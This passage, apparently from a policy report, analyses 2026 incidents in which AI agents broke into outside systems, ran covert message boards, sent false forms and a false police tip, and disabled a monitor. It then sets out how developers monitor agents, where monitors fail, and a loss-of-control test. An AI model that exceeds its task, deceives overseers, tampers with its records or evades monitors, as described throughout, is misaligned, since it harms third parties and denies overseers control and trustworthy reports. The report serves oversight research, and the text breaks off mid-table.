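The restart was probably the most consequential decision in the record. The people who made it misunderstood what they were dealing with, partly because they had not heard about the May observation or the June finding. They might well have decided differently if they had known that agents had been communicating covertly for eight weeks, had reached the internet before, and had taken over the server within the past two weeks.

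### Why Hugging Face noticed first

Between July 8 and July 13, OpenAI failed to detect the agents' activity. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI records no alert from any of this activity.

Agents wrote explicitly in their chain of thought that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". But OpenAI had mostly used its chain-of-thought monitoring for the coding agents its staff work with, not for research runs like these. No person, and no software that could raise an alarm, was checking what the agents wrote.

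Hugging Face had much less information, because it had no access to the agents' reasoning and didn't know which model it was facing or who was running it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model filtered its security alerts for real threats, and the company recognised the break-in from several signals taken together. Its staff then used other AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which would normally have taken days.

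The people cleaning up after OpenAI's test first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. OpenAI had turned off similar safeguards for its test. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines.

By July 13, about two days after the first leak, Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It had some luck, because at around 01:30 on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI doesn't claim to have stopped them deliberately. Hugging Face's alerting may also have been slow. The attack fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed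 its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 was another signal for OpenAI. It described an autonomous system, apparently built on security research tools, that worked through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had been running a security benchmark with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, and had rebuilt a server after agents took it over ten days before. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

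This was a natural reading for anyone who didn't know about the earlier incidents, though it looks absurd in hindsight. Companies often learn about break-ins at their suppliers, and they first ask whether their own data is safe. The right company had read the public information but misunderstood it, which added another three or four days of delay.

### The alert of July 19 and the shutdowns

When an alert did come, at 12:03 on July 19, it was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, in runs that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI discovered its part in that intrusion by investigating these later attacks. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, the discovery would have depended on Hugging Face, which had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation and would probably have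 traced the attack to OpenAI eventually.

Five and a half hours is a reasonable response time for a human security team on a Sunday, but agents can do a lot in that time. At 14:43, they read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and the like) from a cloud storage service, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alarm. By 16:00, they had taken full control of an underlying machine, and they then gained administrator rights over its cluster. At 17:34, one agent completed its ExploitGym task. Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

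Over the next day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that had served as message boards. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in to its own systems. By the end of July 20, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running at all. OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

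OpenAI took longer to shut down the model than to shut down the test. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work with the family of research models and secured its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the incident and any models derived from it. On July 28, it assured the public that the research model was deactivated and encrypted. The next day, it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been in light use.

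Perhaps the later steps covered related models that the first order was not meant to include. Even so, the company took nine days from the discovery to find and stop the last version, on its own equipment and with senior management watching. A developer without a complete list of a model's running copies cannot be sure that it has switched the model off.

### What the outside reviewers could check

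Almost everything above about who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI. The company did invite in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices over three visits in late July and August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The reviewers had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a few characters of text), so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked its findings where they could. METR reports that the model made a number of errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

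OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material came from July 7 or later. The review did not cover the sighting in May, the second break-in on July 19, or any of OpenAI's detection and response. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and nobody asked them to confirm it. They saw one transcript from June 26, in which an agent gains administrator access and comes across a message board. The transcript supports OpenAI's account of what the agents were doing in June, but not its account of how staff responded.

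Within those limits, the review found that, in a sample of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour, about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Early on, agents had found a way to work out the correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

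OpenAI's account of this part differs from METR's in places. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and its technical report still presents the attack as a search for answers. Its shorter August post is closer to METR's account. The reviewers had no time to check the classification behind their percentages, so the difference shouldn't be given too much weight. It still matters in practice, because a monitor built to catch agents looking up answers could miss agents that already have the answers and are studying the grader.

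A more serious disagreement is about whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to tamper with records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Both could be true if OpenAI keeps a second set of logs that the agents couldn't reach. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at people, but the reviewers expect they missed some. A developer that relies on its logs to detect misbehaviour needs to know which logs an agent can change.

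METR also searched for agents that had considered warning a human. It found between three and six, but none of them gave a warning, so developers have to rely on monitoring or staff to raise the alarm.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, and METR admits that it was mindful of not discouraging other developers from inviting investigators when it wrote the text. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text notes. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. That seems a little harsh given how much raw material OpenAI handed over, but the objection is fair for the dates and decisions that matter most here, since no outsider has checked them. METR estimates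 that a full inquiry, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What the case does to the four premises

The incident supports the premise that dangerous behaviour appears first inside the developer. The message board existed for 60 days before the intrusion. Internal tests are also where a model runs with the fewest safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. However, the behaviour soon extended outside OpenAI. An agent was using a stranger's Hugging Face token one day after the first message.

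The case gives less support to the idea that only the developer holds the evidence. Only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and training history, without which nobody could have explained what the agents were trying to do. But Hugging Face needed only ordinary security logs to detect the attack, stop it and find OpenAI's name in it. For four days, each company held part of the explanation, and they had to talk to each other to put the parts together.

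Gruetzemacher's argument holds up on stopping the system, because only OpenAI could end the runs. The remaining agents lost their access to Hugging Face on July 13 and returned to attacking OpenAI's own package server the same day. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, though the delays of late July suggest that its ability to shut the system down was less complete than Gruetzemacher assumes.

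Delay made the incident more disruptive to deal with, as the fourth premise predicts. If OpenAI had acted in June, it would have lost some benchmark results. By August, it had rebuilt a computing cluster, locked away a research model and delayed the training of its most advanced systems, while Hugging Face had rebuilt servers and replaced credentials at its own expense. But measures at the two companies were enough throughout, and restrictions on critical infrastructure never came close to being needed. The case doesn't test whether an undetected system would escalate to Gruetzemacher's Class 1.

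None of the four premises covers what went wrong in June. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, although OpenAI improved its detection of exactly these behaviours already knowing what the agents had done. The improved monitoring would have helped in the week of the intrusion, when nobody was watching. On June 27, however, an alert did arrive, and the run continued even after responders found the cause. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would have stopped the June run.

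## Who noticed first in the other incidents of 2026

Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did, which was unusual. In most of the other incidents disclosed in 2026, the developer was apparently the first to recognise what its model had done, and the affected organisation had noticed nothing. This supports the premise that developers hold the decisive evidence. But developers usually found out weeks or months after the event, by searching old logs, so these incidents are weaker support for the claim that they catch dangerous behaviour early.

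Where an account gives only the month, the table gives the lag as a range. "Unknown" means the accounts named below don't include the information.

| Incident | Behaviour | First to recognise it | Developer knew | Affected party or government told | Days until developer knew | Days until notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | January | Anthropic | August | unknown | 182–242 | unknown |
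| Three Claude models break into three organisations during tests | from April | Anthropic | July 24 | July 27 | 85–114 (earliest case) | 88–117 (earliest case) |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test by Irregular | May | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Meta's incident during a test by Irregular | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
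| Claude files US visa forms | one in May, 19 in August (year disputed) | Anthropic, apparently | unknown | October 8 | unknown | 130–160 (May form) |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | OpenAI | by August 12 | September 10 | at most 54 | 83 |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in UK AI Security Institute tests (122 runs) | unknown | the institute's testers | unknown | made public August 4 | unknown | unknown |
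| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false homicide tip | July 18 | Anthropic | September 28 | October 7 | 72 | 81 |
| OpenAI training-run incident | September 20 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Claude gets past a paywall on Georgia vote counts | unknown | Anthropic, apparently | unknown | early October | unknown | unknown |

In the four cases with enough dates for a calculation, the developer took roughly eight weeks or longer to find out.

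The British case went differently because people were watching while the agent worked. The testers stopped within an hour of noticing something odd, but nobody has said how long the agent had been misbehaving by then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Its testers therefore had an obvious reason to watch the traffic. Anthropic believed its own tests were sealed off, so it had less reason to look.

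### Anthropic's unread transcripts

An outside company, Irregular, supplied the tests that led to Anthropic's break-ins. In each test, Claude had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and was told that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model each attacked real organisations.

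Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21. It began its review on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

The search took about a day, but the earliest case had gone unnoticed for roughly three months because nobody had searched. According to Anthropic's later assessment, each test run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone checking the logs every few hours could have stopped even the shortest run partway through. Anthropic lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have helped.

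One outside party reacted quickly. Mythos 5 had published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. PyPI presumably treated the package as ordinary malware, since Anthropic later had to tell PyPI's staff about the incident. The removal limited the damage, but it doesn't count as detecting a loss of control, because PyPI had no reason to think a model was involved and no means of stopping it.

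Anthropic's fast disclosure made its first account less accurate. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In its later assessment, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

Anthropic had by then rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also been somewhat encouraged in July by the research model, which stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but in most of the reruns that model kept attacking.

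The description of the damage changed too. The July post said that Opus 4.7 had obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Notifying people within three days was still the right choice. An organisation needs to know which of its systems an agent entered, and when, even before anyone can correctly explain the model's reasoning.

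The first search also missed a case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. According to Anthropic, the model did so after it was unable to abort its task. Any live monitor should detect a model trying to abandon a test, but this attempt went unnoticed for more than six months.

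Irregular also ran the tests in which the Google and Meta incidents occurred. The accounts cited here give few details of either. A Ukrainian news report on OpenAI's Medicare breach mentions in passing that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies in May. If the same kind of open connection led to several of these cases, Irregular was better placed than any one developer to spot the pattern, because it could compare tests across its customers. That would be an exception to the claim that only developers can catch such behaviour early, and it would mean that a warning from one developer to its supplier could protect the others.

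### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was also the first to recognise what its agent had done in Australia, but it took much longer than Anthropic to tell anyone. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. When it could not get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports the prime minister's complaint that the agent found a way around the portal's clear refusals.

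Those refusals could have alerted Services Australia, but the agency apparently knew nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. OpenAI didn't know either until it began reviewing billions of old evaluation and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on November 23:

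- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally.
- At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- At 2:12 p.m. on September 11, staff found the message during a daily sweep.
- On September 15, they confirmed the flaw, and at 6 p.m. they took the portal offline.
- On September 19, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

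Nearly 89 days passed between the breach and the moment the portal went offline. OpenAI's discovery accounts for about 60% of that, its silence after discovery for about a third, and the agency's own handling for the remaining 6% or so. (The government's figure of 84 days until notice combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. In Australian time it was 83.)

Better detection would not have prevented OpenAI's 29-day silence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During that time, OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government server but the server's owner did not, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

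OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. That rating was reasonable for a data breach, but it did not reflect the more worrying fact that an agent with a harmless research task had treated a refusal as an obstacle. The rating may also have delayed recognition of the incident as an AI problem. OpenAI's email described the matter as a security vulnerability, and the agency's staff spent their first days confirming and fixing the flaw. They had not contacted the AI Safety Institute by September 19, when someone in the minister's office asked whether they had.

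### The visa forms and the homicide tip

According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official confirmed that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. The model did not have to break into anything to do so. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic contacted officials on October 8.

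Anthropic tests its models on both simulated and real websites. In an example from its October disclosure, a model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form but could not use it and submitted the real form instead. Anthropic did not say which agency received the form, so it is unclear whether it was one of the visa applications.

Accounts differ on when the model filed most of the 20 visa applications. PJ Media dates the batch of 19 to August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates it to August 2026, after a single application in May. The batch went unreported for more than 13 months if the 2025 date is right, or for five to ten weeks if the 2026 date is right. But the later date would also mean that the model filed the batch after Anthropic had begun searching for unauthorised activity and disclosed its first three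 incidents.

The later date is possible because Anthropic searched in stages. It first examined cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off, and later extended the search to tests in which Claude was meant to use the internet, and to less serious behaviour.

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to submit a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

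The site flagged the false homicide tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. As with PyPI, an automated defence prevented harm without revealing that an AI model was responsible. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, ended the automated testing process behind it, and notified the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Eight-ninths of the delay passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, so a promise to report faster would have made little difference.

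These cases are the best support for the premise that only the developer has the evidence. A break-in can leave traces that a competent security team will recognise, but a form with invented contents looks like the many that agencies receive from careless or dishonest people. Only the company with the transcript could tell that a machine had written this one and why.

The tip is less clearly a precursor incident, since nothing in the model's instructions plainly forbade it. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That seems plausible, but in that case a monitor that looks only for broken rules would have no reason to flag the submission. To flag it, the monitor would also have to take into account what the form was for and who would read it.

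### METR's 44 earlier incidents

METR had gathered a larger collection before any of the summer's incidents became public. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they use AI internally.

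METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

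Part of the evidence was a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 and divides them by source:

| Source | Incidents | How METR obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | A quick review picked out the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for cases described in enough detail: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post |
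| Participating companies | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It graded each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, although seven of the incidents involved that model.

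Twenty-five of the 44 incidents combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them if someone had applied it. Agents often overreached or deceived to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

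The summer's cases mostly fit this description. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence in its four break-ins, and a later search of the transcripts revealed all of them. They went unnoticed at first because nobody had read the transcripts at the time. This is encouraging for developers, because reading logs is much easier than detecting an agent that hides what it has done.

This is less encouraging than it looks, because an agent that had successfully erased its tracks would be the least likely to appear in METR's catalogue. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Anthropic later disclosed an incident it had missed, a break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The break-in had already happened when METR did its assessment, with unusually good access to the company, but it could not have been in the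 May report because Anthropic did not find it until August.

### Why the cases give no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of incidents detected divided by the number that occurred. The cases above include only some of the detected incidents and don't show how many occurred. An incident becomes public only if it is detected and then disclosed, so the number of known incidents is roughly the true number multiplied by the probability of detection and the probability that a detected incident is disclosed.

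Suppose ten incidents are known. If developers detect 80% of incidents and disclose all of those, about 12 or 13 occurred. If they detect 20% and disclose half of those, 100 occurred. The ten known cases look the same either way. These percentages are invented, and no one has published real ones.

Anthropic's figures come closest to giving an incident rate. In its first review, six of 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. But this rate applies only to a particular collection of tests, and it is rough because the search missed transcripts from at least one further incident.

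Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the same four break-ins and nothing else of similar severity, which is fairly good evidence that the transcripts don't contain many undiscovered break-ins. The search is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because the first scan might have missed agents that used an internal server as a message board, as OpenAI's did.

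The reviewer's weaknesses also affect the count. When Anthropic tested a newer monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The reasoning an agent uses to justify an action to itself could therefore also keep the incident out of the statistics.

The known cases also depend on what companies disclose. Twenty-one of METR's 24 public incidents came from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and none from Google or Meta. Anthropic publishes long descriptions of its models' failures, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Ranking companies by known incidents would mostly penalize those that look for incidents and report them.

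Affected organisations can also keep a case quiet. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* reports that Claude obtained aggregate vote counts from behind a paywall, and that Anthropic informed Georgia's secretary of state and the White House about three weeks before the public learned of it. A source told Axios that federal officials had urged the state office to disclose the incident, without success. The security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. There may be good reasons to wait while staff repair a system, but the public count of incidents then depends partly on people who would prefer to avoid publicity.

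The disclosures also don't show when incidents became more common. They cluster between July and October largely because OpenAI and Anthropic began searching their archives after the Hugging Face intrusion, so their timing mainly reflects how quickly the companies worked through old records. According to news reports that circulated in the Australian government in September, OpenAI disclosed six new incidents, with further reports to follow within six or 12 business days, depending on how much investigation each one needed. Infosecurity Magazine mentions another OpenAI case from early that month, involving a German wiki. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had tried to gain access to a range of government websites.

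The known lags are probably too short for a similar reason, since a lag can be measured only after someone discovers the incident. If an agent did something in August 2026 and its developer discovered it after 50 days, the case is already in the table, but a similar case that takes a year to discover is still missing. The average lag could therefore rise as more old incidents come to light, even if developers are getting faster at catching new ones.

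Developers could measure detection more directly by staging misbehaviour in their own systems, without telling the monitoring staff, and recording how much of it the staff catch and how soon. They would then know how much misbehaviour there was to catch, at least of the kinds they had thought to stage.

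## How developers watch their own models

A developer can learn of worrying model behaviour from five sources: alerts from its computers and networks, records of what agents did, software that reads agents' reasoning, tests before release, and employees who notice something odd. Tests can give a warning before a model does any real work. The other four give one only once the behaviour has begun, and some do so much sooner than others.

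### Where a warning can come from

Infrastructure alerts come from ordinary security tools, which monitor machines and accounts for events such as network scans, outages and new administrator accounts. They can arrive within minutes, and they don't depend on anything the model writes. But they show only effects, so responders can't tell from them alone whether an agent, an employee or an outside hacker is responsible. They are also poor at catching agents that misuse access they legitimately have. Agents at OpenAI first used the package server to reach the internet on May 26, and the first infrastructure alert that OpenAI records came 32 days later. The company is now adding sensors on individual machines and tripwires, which are decoys that an agent doing its job has no reason to touch.

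Records of an agent's actions include the commands it ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. They are the best material for reconstructing an incident, and Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on them when they searched their archives. But developers can't detect an incident from these records until someone reads them, which took months in several of this year's cases. Actions can also be ambiguous. In a hacking test, for example, an attack on the wrong server looks much like an attack on the right one. METR also found agents that appeared to run one command while running another, so developers should compare these records with network logs that the agent cannot change.

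Reading the chain of thought can supply the missing motive. An agent may write down a plan before carrying it out, so software that reads the plan promptly could raise an alarm before harm occurs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It works only if the model writes down what matters, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes did not. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity, may detect some of what the written reasoning leaves out. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

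Employees are the most likely to notice something that nobody had thought to look for. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May had no detector for message boards. But people can read only a tiny share of what agents do. By March 2026, OpenAI's software had reviewed tens of millions of interactions with internal coding agents, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. How quickly a sighting leads to a warning depends on whether the employee understands what they saw and tells someone, which is a matter for the company's reporting rules.

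Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable way to monitor it. On October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

### What tests before release can predict

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes between fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for failures. Fixed tests are good for comparing one model version with the next because the conditions stay the same. However, they miss risks their designers didn't anticipate, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

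The tests also tend to be too short. OpenAI found that one model retained its instructions less reliably over long runs, IT Brief UK reports, and the company has since built new tests from incidents in real use. This should improve the tests, but someone still has to catch the first case of each new problem by other means.

A more ambitious use of tests is to estimate how close a model is to loss of control. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November, borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. They divide these three factors into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks:

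- **Misaligned motive:** curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy
- **Harm-enabling capability:** autonomy, cyber capability, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- **Monitoring evasion:** awareness of the situation, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion, and sabotage of controls

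The overall score is the product of a model's average results for motive, capability and evasion. A hypothetical model that averaged 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12 overall. A very capable model with almost no misaligned motive therefore scores near zero, which is appropriate if loss of control requires all three factors.

To test whether the score is predictive, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent short of memory on a shared machine can shut down a competing agent. In another, an agent can persuade a more privileged agent to lend its access. A case counts as a failure only if the agent achieves the harmful objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, does not detect this when given the whole record.

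Across 13 models, the overall score had a strong correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Because the sample is small, a standard calculation gives a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, and even that treats the models as unrelated, although five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The score is better at ranking models than at predicting where a particular model will fail. When Huang and colleagues predicted how each model would do in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, which means the score explains only about a third of the variation.

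The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider below a substantial level. Models were good at recognising their situation (0.71 on average) but much less inclined to sabotage controls (0.21) or deliberately underperform (0.18). Letting Qwen models reason before answering raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%. Capability alone did not determine the risk, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar abilities.

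The word "predict" may be too strong. The scenarios were designed around the same aspects that the score measures, so some correlation was probably to be expected. Some scenarios also push the agent hard toward misbehaving. In one published example, the instructions tell the agent to keep an unauthorised copy of malicious code, so a failure partly reflects obedience to a bad instruction. The agents from the summer had no such instruction. Nobody has yet compared the scores with real incidents, and developers have since released several generations of models more capable than those in the study.

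The framework may be more useful for deciding what to fix and what to monitor. On the model Qwen3.5-27B, training aimed only at its worst motives cut the failure rate from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives did no better and reduced general ability more. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was prone to cut the failure rate only from 32% to 30%. The rate fell by 11 points in scenarios about competition between agents and by five points in those about agents cooperating against controls, so it must have risen in the remaining scenarios for the average to fall by only two points. A monitor focused on known weaknesses may therefore miss more of the other failures. Combining the targeted training with the informed monitor brought the rate down to 22%.

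### How OpenAI combines its sources

OpenAI now checks its agents in stages, with light checks on a lot of activity and resource-intensive ones on a little. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) numbers the stages from 0 to 3, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes what each does.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI sets to be oversensitive. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes consider harmless. If the probes miss a behaviour in all 14 sessions where it occurs, the chance that at least one of those sessions reaches the next layer is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. With 45 sessions, it is about 90%. The sample is therefore a reasonable way to find repeated behaviour, but it has only a 5% chance of catching something that happens in a single session.

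At Layer 1, an AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and starts at this layer. So does reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) on the most advanced models. The reviewer checks both at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. Because a turn can be very long, OpenAI is moving toward a check at least every 30 minutes.

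A flag brings in an investigative agent at Layer 2, which can read the rest of the flagged agent's history, look up the test's purpose and run code in isolation. One version investigates security incidents that may need someone to intervene, and another investigates behaviour that researchers may want to study. Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and earlier incidents. That comparison would have been useful in June, when OpenAI's responders knew about scanning inside the network but not about the administrator account.

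High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI's goal in August was 30. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

OpenAI deliberately does not let these monitors affect training rewards. When a monitor flags a training example, the company keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged. If a model received a lower reward whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, it might learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning, and OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit rewards while concealing it. Leaving rewards unchanged helps keep the monitor useful, but the model may continue to be rewarded for the flagged behaviour unless staff intervene or another part of training discourages it.

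### Why most alerts are false

Several layers are necessary because worrying behaviour is rare, and even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are worrying. A monitor catches 90% of the worrying sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
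- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions, yet only one in 112 of its alerts is real. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. After a few weeks, the reviewers would probably start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

Now the developer adds a review that keeps 90% of the true alerts and discards 99% of the false ones. About 8.1 true and 10 false alerts remain each day, so nearly half of the alerts people see are real, and one person can check them all in three hours. But the developer misses 1.9 of the 10 real cases each day instead of one, or about 330 more a year.

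The extra review cannot catch a session that the monitor missed, but it makes a more sensitive monitor practical. Suppose the developer adjusts the monitor to catch 99% of worrying sessions, but this means it also flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Design | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Worrying sessions missed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
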